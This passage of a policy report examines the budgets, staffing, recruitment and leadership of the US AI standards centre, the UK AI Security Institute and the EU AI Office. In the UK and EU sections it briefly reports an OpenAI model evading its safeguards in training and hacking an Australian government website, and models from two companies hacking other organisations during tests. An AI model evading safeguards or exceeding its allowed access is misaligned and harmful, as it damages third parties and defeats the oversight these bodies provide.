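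That ceiling is about $95,000 above the top of the General Schedule. It would still be far below what AI companies pay their best researchers, but it would help the centre compete for team leaders. At the June meeting, Obernolte proposed removing the limit of 15 but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number, according to Roll Call.

He also proposed a budget of $100 million, calling $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities. He withdrew that proposal too, saying the right sum would be clearer when the bill was ready for the House floor. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, supported an increase but did not want the figure to endanger the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, would have voted for the $100 million, according to FedScoop.

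Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had already proposed the larger figure, $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, in a draft published three weeks earlier, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. They later split the draft into 11 bills for different committees. The science committee had approved the bills assigned to it by the end of the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte hoped to recombine them for a vote in December.

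Even if the bill becomes law, Congress will still have to appropriate the $20 million, and the centre's legal basis would expire after five years. If the bill were enacted in December 2026, the legal basis would expire in December 2031, less than three months into the last fiscal year for which the bill authorises funding. A researcher considering a long career at the centre would have more security than she has now, but the centre would still not be permanent.

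### The Institute for Progress estimate

In May 2026 the Institute for Progress published an estimate that the centre would need $26 million a year to carry out the AI Action Plan in a limited version, or $84 million in a fully equipped one. The limited version could test new American and foreign models for the most serious dangers and set basic standards. The fully equipped version could test more often and more thoroughly, work closely with intelligence agencies and take a leading role in international standards.

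The model starts from the cost of one employee. IFP takes the top General Schedule salary, $195,200, and multiplies it by 1.8 for benefits and running costs. It adds 10% for other overheads, then adds 10% of the resulting sum for contracts and grants and 8% for computing.

| Step | Annual cost per person |
|---|---|
| Salary | $195,200 |
| Multiplied by 1.8 | $351,360 |
| Plus 10% for other overheads | $386,496 |
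| Plus 18% for contracts, grants and computing | $456,065 |

Dividing $10 million by $456,065 gives about 22 people. The same calculation turns the other budgets into approximate numbers of full-time staff.

| Budget | Full-time staff it would support |
|---|---|
| $10 million (annual appropriation) | 22 |
| $15 million (fiscal 2026 with the loan) | 33 |
| $20 million (H.R. 9363) | 44 |
| $26 million (limited centre) | 57 |
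| $27 million (president's request) | 59 |
| $84 million (equipped centre) | 184 |
| $100 million (Obernolte's estimate) | 219 |

These numbers depend heavily on the assumed salary. IFP uses one salary for all staff, and acknowledges that this overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. At the $128,000 average in NIST's fiscal 2025 request, $10 million would support 33 people instead of 22. At an average of $250,000, which the centre might have to pay if it hired mainly senior engineers, the same sum would support only 17.

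IFP may also count some overheads twice. It bases the multiplier of 1.8 on the ratio of NIST's internal operating costs to its salaries. Those operating costs should already include much of the cost of buildings and support services, but IFP then adds another 10%. Without that addition, $10 million would support 24 people, so the effect is small.

IFP's allowance for computing looks more doubtful. It is about $31,000 per employee, or less than $700,000 a year for a centre of 22. Developers may provide free access to their own models, but the centre has to pay for its other computing. If that cost three times as much as IFP assumes, the centre could afford about three fewer people.

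The number of staff the centre needs is harder to check than their cost. IFP based its staffing estimate on conversations with members of leading evaluation organisations and on comparisons with bodies such as the UK institute. The equipped centre's four main areas of work add up to $52 million. Adding one support worker for every six to ten other staff, plus the overheads, contracts and computing, would bring this to between $74 million and $79 million. The remaining $5 million to $10 million presumably pays for leadership and other staff outside that ratio.

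IFP also assumes that the centre can use its tests for many years without major changes, so engineers can move on to other work once they have built them. That is optimistic, because a test reveals little about new models once they all pass it. If the centre had to keep replacing its tests, $84 million would be too low, but other agencies could share the cost of chemical, biological and nuclear tests.

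The estimate is also for a fully staffed centre. A centre with perhaps 30 people could not sensibly recruit another 150 in one year, however much money Congress gave it, because its few experienced testers would spend most of their time interviewing and training. IFP is campaigning for a larger centre and has reason to present the full cost as an immediate need. Its lower figure is a more realistic target for the next year or two and is close to what the president requested.

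### Burns, Fall and an acting director

Collin Burns lost his job as director within days of being appointed in April 2026. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Associated Press also described a director hired and fired within days but did not give the reason, so the Anthropic explanation rests on the Post's reporting.

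Burns had worked for Anthropic, one of the companies whose models he was to test, so he would have had a real conflict of interest as director. This could have become very awkward in June, when the administration imposed export controls that made Anthropic withdraw two models from public use, then lifted them at the end of the month. But Burns's employment history should have been checked before he was hired. The British government had dealt with Ian Hogarth's investment in Anthropic by making him sell it.

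Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took charge of the centre a week after the Post's report. He left in July after three months. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed his departure to MeriTalk, and Axios reported that he was resigning. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became the centre's acting director and still held both posts in November. By then the centre had been without a permanent director for longer than H.R. 9363 would allow.

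Under the October plan, the three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to CNA's summary of a report by The Information. Six months earlier, at about the time Burns left, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said the move was planned because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

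It is unclear whether the three had moved by 8 November, when the Associated Press described a looser arrangement in which staff reported informally to a White House office. If the centre has 22 to 33 employees, the three are about a tenth of its staff, and probably a much larger share of those with authority to run its projects.

### Recruitment and independence

Burns's removal probably discouraged some of the people the centre most needs. Kratsios told the House science committee in July that government struggles to recruit experts who could easily earn more elsewhere, and that he wanted them to come for "tours of duty". Such tours depend on people moving between AI companies and government, and someone at Anthropic or OpenAI would have to give up a very well-paid job knowing that her time there might later count against her.

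The White House may examine a director far more closely than an engineer, so Burns's case does not show that the centre has turned away ordinary recruits from Anthropic. Without figures for applications, offers or resignations, outsiders cannot measure the effect on staffing. But candidates also have to consider who will be in charge when they arrive, and in 2026 that changed three times in four months.

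Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in these posts. Political pressure could also be used against a company that had fallen out with the administration. Either way, developers and the public would have less reason to trust the results, and researchers who wanted to publish their work would have less reason to join.

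The centre had stopped publishing by August, so the planned move in October cannot have caused the stop, although Kratsios and Cairncross had reportedly been involved since the spring. H.R. 9363 would let the director choose whether to publish an evaluation, so it would not force the centre to resume. The director would also need a company's consent before releasing information the company had supplied.

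### Influence and money

Supporters of closer ties to the White House argue that such ties could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. The June order had put other agencies in charge of developing classified tests, and officials who work beside the president's advisers may be better placed to win back some of that work. Better access could also help recruitment, since some researchers care more about whether anyone acts on their findings than about which department pays them.

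Trump's new Super Intelligence Force shows how uncertain that influence is. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* names four senior officials who will lead it, none of them from NIST or the centre. One is Scott Kupor, whose Office of Personnel Management can approve faster federal hiring, so the force could help the centre if he took an interest. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, complained that nobody knew whether its leader, Jay Clayton, would have any say in reviewing advanced models.

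The White House has little money of its own to offer. Kratsios's office has a budget of $8 million and requested the same for fiscal 2027, according to a House Science Committee hearing document (2026). The centre receives more than that. White House support could matter more inside NIST. IFP estimates that about 70% of NIST's $1.1 billion research account is flexible, and Raman, who now runs both NIST and the centre, could in principle move some of it to the centre. The money would come from laboratories that already face cuts, and under the 2026 budget law he would need Congress's approval to cut any programme by more than 5%.

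H.R. 9363 would give the centre another way to gain influence without moving staff out of NIST. The director would take part in any White House interagency process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and Kratsios's office. The three senior officials would stay at the centre, where they could hire and train testers.

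## 2025 and 2026: the UK institute passes 100 technical staff

The UK institute roughly tripled its technical staff, from over 30 in May 2024 to over 100 by June 2026, while the US centre stayed on $10 million a year. The institute's budget could have paid for many more staff, but finding and keeping experienced researchers was harder than funding them. In 2026 the institute lost its chief scientist and its full-time chief technology officer.

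### More than 100, but how many more?

It is unclear when the institute passed 100 technical staff. It claimed "100+" by June 2026, and on 7 November the AI Security Institute still listed "over 100" on its homepage and described its team as "scaling quickly". Growing from about 30 to about 100 in 25 months is a net gain of nearly three people a month. "Over 100" is only a minimum, so the institute may have grown a lot or hardly at all between June and November.

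Ministers' answers to Parliament add little. On 1 July 2025 Feryal Clark, then a junior minister, told MPs that the institute had "one of the world's largest teams dedicated to AI security", with recruits from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, includes her answer in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In March 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what the government was doing to strengthen the institute's capacity and resources. Baroness Lloyd described the institute's foreign partnerships in reply but gave no figure for staff or money (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

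In a February 2024 parliamentary answer, the minister Saqib Bhatti said that the department's AI Policy Directorate and the institute together had roughly 200 officials, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The institute had 23 technical researchers at the time. Reading the 200 as the institute's own staff would make it appear, wrongly, to have shrunk by half by 2026.

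The numbers are missing partly because the institute was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Directorates do not normally publish their own accounts, which is where a separate public body would report its headcount, full-time equivalents and staff turnover.

By November the institute had a Talent and Operations directorate, which included a business operations team with its own workplace technology team. With this many layers of support, the institute's total staff was probably well above the New York Times's figure of roughly 100.

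### Four sums of money

Press reports and government announcements give four different figures for the institute's funding. The figures overlap, so adding them would count some of the money twice.

| Sum | Period | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million | one financial year, apparently 2025–26 | annual budget |
| £240 million | April 2026 to March 2030 | £60 million a year for four years |
| £360 million | not stated | total backing, as reported in May 2026 |
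| £120 million | not stated | addition in the October 2026 Budget |

The £240 million comes from the 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported it as part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. The £240 million that the UK government listed for the institute when it announced its research budgets is the same money. In its research plans, DSIT divides it into £60 million a year for four years, after a year at £66 million.

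The award therefore left the institute with £6 million less per year, a cut of 9% before inflation. In June 2026 the institute still advertised £66 million per financial year on its website, although the first £60 million year had begun in April. It may not have updated the page, or it may receive some money that the research plans leave out.

In September 2026 an opinion article in Mint credited the institute with £240 million "in 2025" and an annual budget of about £66 million. The £240 million is the institute's yearly budget from 2026 onwards, not a separate sum, and only about £30 million of it covered the months up to that September.

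The £360 million is harder to explain because the New York Times article gives no breakdown. It happens to equal £240 million plus £120 million, but the newspaper published it five months before the Budget. Adding the roughly £50 million a year the institute had in 2024 to the £66 million and the £240 million gives £356 million, so the figure may cover 2024 to 2030, though this is a guess.

John Healey, the chancellor, included the extra £120 million in his Budget of 28 October 2026. The institute is to spend it on testing new AI systems and developing technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million would cover or how many jobs it would fund, although it announced £23 million for another body, the AI Economics Institute, "over the next three years". If the £120 million covers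 the three financial years from April 2027, the institute's budget will rise from £60 million a year to £100 million. Spread over five years, it would add only £24 million a year.

### Salaries, grants and computing

Technical salaries probably take up less than a quarter of the institute's budget. A researcher in the middle of Level 5 earns £110,000, including the technical allowance. Employer pension contributions and National Insurance raise the cost to about £144,000, so 100 such researchers would cost about £14.4 million a year. The true average depends on how many senior staff the institute employs.

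The institute also funds outside researchers. It launched a £5 million Challenge Fund in March 2025, according to the UK government, and by June 2026 it reported total grant funding of more than £15 million, without specifying the period. Even if it had paid out £15 million in one year, grants and technical salaries together would have used only about half of a £60 million budget.

The Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. The institute contributes to the fund alongside companies, charities and other governments. Adding the £27 million to the £15 million would therefore include other funders' money in the institute's total, and probably count some of the institute's own money twice.

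Most of the institute's computing is also outside its budget. It has priority access to national computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, which it shares with other users. Its own spending on running models is not public, but it could be large because researchers may send a model thousands of automated prompts in a single test.

On these estimates, doubling the technical team would cost about £14 million more a year, plus support staff and computing. The £120 million would cover that comfortably if the government spread it over three years. Money was a much smaller obstacle for the UK institute than for the US centre.

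### Criminal misuse and the jobs that followed

The institute changed its hiring priorities after February 2025, when the government renamed it and focused it more clearly on national security. It dropped work on bias and freedom of speech, a decision the fact-checking organisation Full Fact criticised. In July it started recruiting people to study how criminals use AI, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push*. The jobs included a leader for the criminal misuse team and a research engineer to test how AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could help criminals.

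The new team was to model the risks, do technical research and develop interventions. The institute had not yet decided what the interventions would be. The team's leader would presumably have to help decide, and so would need to understand policing as well as machine learning. Few of the research leaders the institute hired in 2023 had that background.

The institute kept recruiting for its older work. When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, explained the new name in *Letter AI Security Institute*, he warned that dangers might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. In June 2026 the institute listed seven examples of its research areas, including hacking, safeguards, human control of AI systems and AI's influence on people's views. If 100 technical staff were divided evenly among these seven areas, each would have about 14, or fewer if some engineers were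 set aside to maintain the institute's shared tools.

Many of the jobs the AI Security Institute advertised in 2026 were for running a larger organisation, including a technical programme manager, a head of finance and a pay and reward lead. In November its careers page listed a vacancy for a workplace technology engineer directly below a notice that there were "no open roles" on the technical side, so the list may have been incomplete. If the notice was accurate, the institute had stopped advertising for researchers less than four weeks after it was promised £120 million in the Budget. It may have stopped because it was still waiting to learn when the money would arrive.

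Applicants for technical jobs send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and then have two to four interviews, including one with the institute's leadership. For its other jobs, the institute does not require applicants to use the format that civil service interviewers often expect, in which candidates describe a situation, their task, their action and the result. This makes applying easier for people from companies and universities, who may never have learned the format.

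### Recruits from abroad and from intelligence

The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who studied computer science at Harvard, leads the team that tries to break models' safeguards. He chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, according to the New York Times article in The Indian Express. Applicants for policy and operations jobs have to meet the civil service's nationality rules, which generally require Commonwealth citizenship, settled status or a similar connection to Britain.

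Security clearance limits what some foreign recruits can do. Not every job requires it, but the two lower levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. An American researcher who moves to London in January 2027 for a two-year "tour of duty" could start at once in a job that needs no clearance. She would not normally qualify for a job that requires clearance until January 2029, when her tour is due to end.

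Recruits from the intelligence services, by contrast, often arrive with clearance and know how the security agencies work, though fewer of them will have trained large AI models. The institute needs them because it shares some findings only with certain government agencies and companies. They are also used to government pay, so the technical allowance may look generous to them. The New York Times described the institute's staff as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers.

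Ollie Ilott was still director in November 2024. In May 2026 the interim director was Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. An interim director with Beaumont's contacts can run an organisation well, but the lack of a permanent one may have put off some senior candidates, as it may have at the US centre.

The institute's staff can work in London or in government offices in six other British cities. Its careers page does not mention the San Francisco office that ministers announced in 2024, so most foreign recruits apparently have to move to Britain.

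### The senior departures of 2026

Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, announced in 2026 that he would return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and start a non-profit to research AI alignment. He remained an adviser to the institute. In *Reflections on AISI*, he urged experienced research directors to "come and do my job". Researchers from the institute's alignment team joined him at the non-profit, so the institute lost several people who had worked closely together.

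Jade Leung gave up her full-time job as chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. She had also been the prime minister's adviser on AI. The government promised to appoint a new adviser but did not mention a new chief technology officer.

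Two of the five leaders whom the AI Security Institute named on its website in June had left their posts by late November. The institute kept some access to both, but a part-time vice-chair cannot do the daily work of a chief technology officer, such as interviewing candidates and deciding which tests to run first.

Neither Irving nor Leung left for an AI company, so their departures are poor evidence for the common view that companies are hiring away the institute's talent, although the pay gap makes that view plausible. Junior researchers may well leave for companies more often, but there is no public turnover rate.

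Andy Burnham's new government abolished DSIT in July 2026 and moved the AI Security Institute to the centre of government, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. By 18 November the institute described itself as part of the Cabinet Office. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the Lords, warned that any such reorganisation takes 12 months, long enough for three generations of advanced AI models to appear. He asked the government to make sure the institute kept its momentum.

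Tarassenko's worry is reasonable, because DSIT had dealt with the institute's recruitment exceptions and pay, and officials in a new department would have to learn why a programme manager earns £105,000. But the institute recruited fastest in 2023, when its chair reported directly to the prime minister as well as to the technology secretary. Moving closer to Downing Street could restore some of that influence.

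### New rivals inside government

The October Budget also created bodies that will want to hire some of the same people. It set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond when AI agents go rogue, according to Professional Security (2026). The need for such a unit had become clear in September, when it emerged that an OpenAI model had evaded its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, The Straits Times reported.

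The agentic unit will probably be the institute's closest competitor for technical staff. Its investigators will have to work out from an agent's records what it did and why, and how to stop it doing it again. The institute employs people with these skills to study hacking, autonomy and the control of AI systems. If the £40 million lasted three years and half of it paid for technical staff at the institute's rates, the unit could employ about 45, nearly half the institute's published minimum.

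The unit's effect on the institute's staffing depends largely on where the government puts it, which is not yet clear. Inside the institute, it would add to the headcount and could share testers with the existing teams. A separate unit would need its own permission to pay the technical allowance. Without the allowance, researchers would take a large pay cut by moving there, so few would probably leave the institute. But the unit would then struggle to recruit good researchers, which would give ministers a strong reason to extend the allowance to it.

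The AI Biosecurity Lab has more money, £100 million, but its work overlaps less with the institute's. The lab is meant to use AI to detect and track biological threats, which requires people who understand disease surveillance and genetic data, whereas the institute's biologists mainly test whether a chatbot would help someone make a weapon. At the time of the Budget, the government had not yet given further details of the lab, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*.

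Even so, the two bodies could compete for the few people who know both biology and advanced AI. techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, describes AI biosecurity in *Budget Bytes* (2026) as a very specific field that needs specialised talent. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab cannot pay salaries with these credits, but they could attract researchers who want to run large experiments.

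The Budget's other cyber projects will add to the demand for staff. A new £70 million centre at the National Cyber Security Centre will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and its staff will need many of the same skills as the institute's hacking researchers. The government also plans a centre in Manchester to train AI and cyber specialists, which should eventually increase the supply, but its first trainees are unlikely to be ready to lead a research team when the new bodies do most of their hiring.

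## 2026: EU enforcement begins and the Commission adds posts

The AI Office had about 145 staff on 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose AI models. Roughly half worked in the two units that enforce the AI Act. The AI Safety unit, which oversees the most capable models, had between 35 and just over 40 people. The Commission hopes to recruit about 40 more people for enforcement during 2027, although at least one widely published news report described such recruits as already joining.

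### The new powers

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only ask companies to cooperate. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the three powers the office gained in August 2026. The office can demand documents and information from a company. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can order the company to fix the problem or, in an extreme case, to withdraw the model from the European market.

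Fines for breaking the rules can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that withholds information or refuses access to a model faces a fine of up to 1% or €7.5 million.

Each power probably takes more staff to use than the one before. A few lawyers and engineers can draft a list of questions, but an evaluation needs people who can test an advanced model. A company would very likely go to court over an order to withdraw its main product, so the AI Office would have to document every step that led to the order.

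By this time, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as the office's chief scientific adviser, a job that had been empty throughout 2025, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

### How many people enforce the Act

Henna Virkkunen's reply to the European Parliament still provides the most authoritative figures, with more than 140 staff in total and over 40 in the AI Safety unit. Piotr Müller, a Polish member, had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. She told him that most people in the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, as Pisonero Hernández reported.

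The press published other figures just before and after enforcement began. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. A Swedish article, Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, cited a total of about 145 from a Commission official and an estimate by an AI researcher, Théophile Touzet, that about 35 people were supervising the most powerful models.

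| Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 125 | Whole AI Office | Commission website, May 2026 |
| More than 140 | Whole AI Office | Virkkunen, before August 2026 |
| About 145 | Whole AI Office | Commission official, in Dagens PS |
| 71 | AI Safety unit plus Regulation and Compliance unit | Politis |
| Over 40 | AI Safety unit | Virkkunen, before August 2026 |
| 36 | Unit that evaluates models | Stan |
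| About 35 | People supervising the most powerful models | Touzet, in Dagens PS |

The three totals for the whole office are compatible. "More than 140" and "about 145" could be the same count, and the Commission had not updated its website since 2025.

Virkkunen's figure of "over 40" for the AI Safety unit conflicts with the later figure of 36. A few people may have left by late July. She may also have counted seconded national experts or administrative staff whom the later figure excludes. The combined figure of 71 does not resolve this, because it leaves 35 people for the Regulation and Compliance unit if the AI Safety unit had 36, and at most 30 if it had over 40, and both are believable.

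A commissioner's answer to Parliament deserves more weight than a press figure, but the safest description of the unit's size is a range of 35 to the low 40s, or between a quarter and 30% of the office. Fewer of those staff can test a model. If the unit had 41 people, "the majority" with technical backgrounds means at least 21 and possibly many more.

The phrase "36-person team" also understates the enforcement staff, because people in the Regulation and Compliance unit take part in investigations too. National authorities in the 27 member states supervise most AI products, so the total number of regulators is much larger. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), on the Czech website AI Founders, left them out when it described 36 officials regulating AI for the whole EU.

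The enforcement staff had grown faster than the rest of the office. In the European Business Review, the German MEP Axel Voss counted about 85 staff roughly half a year before the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, including about 30 who worked specifically on implementing the AI Act. By August 2026 the total had risen by about 70%, and the two enforcement units together had more than twice as many people as the 30 Voss counted. The second comparison is rough because Voss may have separated enforcement from other work differently from the Commission.

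### Where the figure of 38 comes from

The plan for 38 extra staff dates from November 2025, when the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which amends the AI Act. The Omnibus had become law by August 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in medical devices. The AI Office had mainly supervised models, but the Omnibus also made it responsible for supervising some of the products that companies build on them, which the Act calls AI systems.

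The AI Office supervises an AI system if the same company makes both it and the underlying model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. ChatGPT meets the first condition because OpenAI builds it on its own models. If a Belgian company built a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model, a national authority would normally supervise the tool.

In the financial statement attached to its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the European Commission estimated that the new work would need 53 full-time equivalents, 15 of which it expected to fill with existing staff.

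| Type of staff | Redeployed | Additional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Contract agents, seconded experts and other external staff | 10 | 38 | 48 |
| Total | 15 | 38 | 53 |

Of the ten redeployed external staff, five were to be contract agents with legal and procedural expertise, three were to set up a "sandbox", and two were to manage IT tools. The sandbox is a supervised scheme in which companies can develop and test AI products before selling them. The Commission wants it running in 2028.

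The figure of 53 additional staff that MLex reported in November 2025 overstates recruitment by 15, because it includes 15 existing staff moved from other tasks. The Commission wrote that its AI Office staff were already fully occupied with implementing the Act, so redeploying 15 of them was bound to slow their other work.

The 53 people would ask companies for documents, training data and, where necessary, the source code of high-risk systems. They would also supervise trials in real-world conditions, handle serious incidents and complaints, and impose penalties. Some products need an independent check before sale, and the AI Office would be responsible for those checks on the systems it supervises.

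Little of the work on this list involves testing the underlying models, which matters for the debate about advanced AI. The Commission expected some overlap, since staff who have evaluated a company's model will understand its chatbot better. But the posts in the Omnibus estimate are for new duties, so they don't fill any gap in the staff already supervising models.

The Commission budgeted about €4.9 million a year for the 48 external staff, or roughly €101,000 each. The five officials would cost €940,000, or €188,000 each, so contract agents were a much cheaper way to expand.

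The plan included no new money. The Commission intended to pay for external staff from the Digital Europe Programme, which also funds grants to companies. For 2027, the money would come from the part of the programme that pays for AI projects. The Commission argued that supervision would help speed up the development and use of AI in Europe, which is one of the programme's aims.

### The call for about 40 contract agents

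The financial statement is only the European Commission's estimate and does not authorise hiring. The European Parliament and the Council decide each year's budget. When the Commission advertised the jobs in 2026, it made them conditional on the 2027 budget and on the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. It also reserved the right to postpone or stop the recruitment.

The call, which closed at midday on 8 September 2026, invited people to express interest in "approximately 40 job opportunities" as contract agents during 2027. On the closing date, the Commission had a list of potential candidates but had not yet hired any of them.

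These 40 jobs are probably the 38 from the Omnibus estimate, rounded up. Both figures refer mainly to contract agents who will enforce the AI Act, and both sets of staff would be at work in 2027. The match is not exact, because the Omnibus estimate allowed for up to five seconded national experts, while the call covers only contract agents. The advertised work also includes evaluating general-purpose models and their most serious risks, which was already the AI Office's job before the Omnibus, so the Commission may have used the Omnibus posts to meet a wider need. Even so, adding the two figures to get 78 would almost certainly count the same jobs twice.

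The recruits will arrive later than the Commission first planned. Its financial statement included six months' pay in 2026 for the 48 external staff, and it wanted the extra staff in place before the rules on AI systems applied. In its first recruitment round for technology specialists, in 2024, the office was still hiring more than eight months after the deadline. With a similar delay, the Commission would still be recruiting in May 2027.

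The Omnibus has made that delay less serious by postponing the rules for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. Someone who starts in the summer of 2027 will still have a few months to prepare. But the transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated images took effect in August 2026, so existing staff have to enforce those in the meantime.

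The Commission wants technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals, but does not specify how many of each. An even split would give the office only ten technology specialists. The call lists ten kinds of technical background, including AI safety, the security of model weights, computer chips, forecasting, and the study of AI's effects on society. The office could hire one expert in each field, or several in some fields and none in others.

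The operations specialists and paralegals may be more useful than their titles suggest. The office has opened separate channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers at AI companies and businesses that rely on another company's model. Without staff to read what comes in, pass it to the right team and track deadlines, the engineers and lawyers would have to spend part of their week on correspondence.

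### Planned staff reported as a new team

On 31 July 2026, two days before the powers took effect, the Associated Press reported that the EU had "rolled out a new team" to control AI companies and was expanding the AI Office "with an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring them (*EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, ABC News, 2026).

No such team had arrived. The existing staff were about to gain new powers, and applications for the extra jobs would stay open for more than five weeks. Politis, also covering the start of enforcement, correctly reported that the Commission expected about 40 positions to become available during 2027.

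Adding the 38 recruits to the existing 145 staff would give a total of 183 for August 2026, which is about a quarter too high. If the recruits arrived in 2027, a reader who relied on the Associated Press article might count them twice.

### The demand for 160 staff

Pour Demain, a policy organisation, published the best-known estimate of the AI Office's staffing needs. In a report that Christoph summarised in May 2026, it found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff by 2030. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts later asked the Commission in an open letter to meet the same target, according to AI Founders.

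The 160 covers only the supervision of general-purpose models, so the starting point is the AI Safety unit's 35 to 40 people, perhaps with some colleagues from Regulation and Compliance, and not the office's total of 145. Growing from 36 to 160 between mid-2026 and the end of 2030 would mean a net gain of about 28 people a year. The office would also have to replace some existing staff, because contract agents can stay for six years at most.

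If the Commission fills all 40 new jobs and keeps its existing staff, the AI Office will have about 185 people, including about 111 in the two enforcement units. Even if every recruit joined the AI Safety unit, it would have roughly 80 people, half the 160 that the think tanks requested. The office's total would therefore exceed 160 without meeting their target. The 2025 recruitment plan reported by Transformer, if completed, would also have produced a staff of at least 160, but across the whole office.

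Dagens PS reports a similar but less precise estimate from Touzet, that supervising the most powerful models will probably require more than 150 people. It does not give a date or explain the calculation. The newspaper may have meant Chloé Touzet, who leads policy work at SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, and who spoke to other journalists about the AI Office that same week. If so, her estimate may not be independent of the think tanks' figure of 160, because these organisations work closely on the same issue.

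Christoph does not explain how Pour Demain arrived at 160 either, so the number is best treated as an informed judgement. The Commission's experience with the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, is one reason to take the number seriously. Christoph points out that the team enforcing that law was larger and could draw on years of work in competition cases. The AI Office has less experience, and few outside evaluators are qualified to test the newest models.

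Only a few companies make the most capable models, and a team of 40 people could do a good deal if it concentrated on five or six of them. Chloé Touzet told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that she wants the office to focus on these companies. But the office also has to check the smaller providers and, since the Omnibus, a large number of AI systems.

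The Commission has responded to doubts about its capacity by pointing to help from outside the AI Office. In her reply to Müller, Virkkunen mentioned the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and a cybersecurity unit elsewhere in her department. In June 2026 the Commission also appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

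The panel's members are advisers who should not appear in any headcount, and they do not make up for a shortage of staff. The AI Office can appoint some of them to carry out evaluations, which would help with technical work. But the panel can also send the office formal warnings about dangerous models, which the office's own staff would have to follow up.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within a month, sending its first formal requests for information in two sets in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked companies how they protect their models, whether outsiders evaluate the models, and how they monitor them after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most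 advanced models.

The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. The companies had to provide the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright law.

Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, written in December by a lawyer named Mätzler, gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely because it was a Monday and 29 August was a Saturday.

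The requests were a sensible way for an office of this size to begin. Its staff could send much the same copyright questions to all 30 companies, but they could not have tested 30 models. Assessing the answers that came back was harder, because judging whether a company's account of its security is true takes technical staff, the kind of staff the office has least of.

The copyright requests are also evidence against AI Founders' prediction that such a small team would act only on complaints. The office chose these companies because they had missed an obligation, without needing an outside complaint.

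*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by 24 November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both companies had disclosed in July that their models had hacked into other organisations during tests. If the Commission asked about those incidents, its specific questions may have come up to four months after the disclosures, although the August requests had already covered security in general.

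On 16 November the AI Office briefed its Advisory Forum, a group of outside organisations, on innovation policy, child protection, cybersecurity, and progress in AI systems that carry out AI research. Preparing such briefings takes time from the same small group of experts who work on enforcement.

### Criticism of the pace

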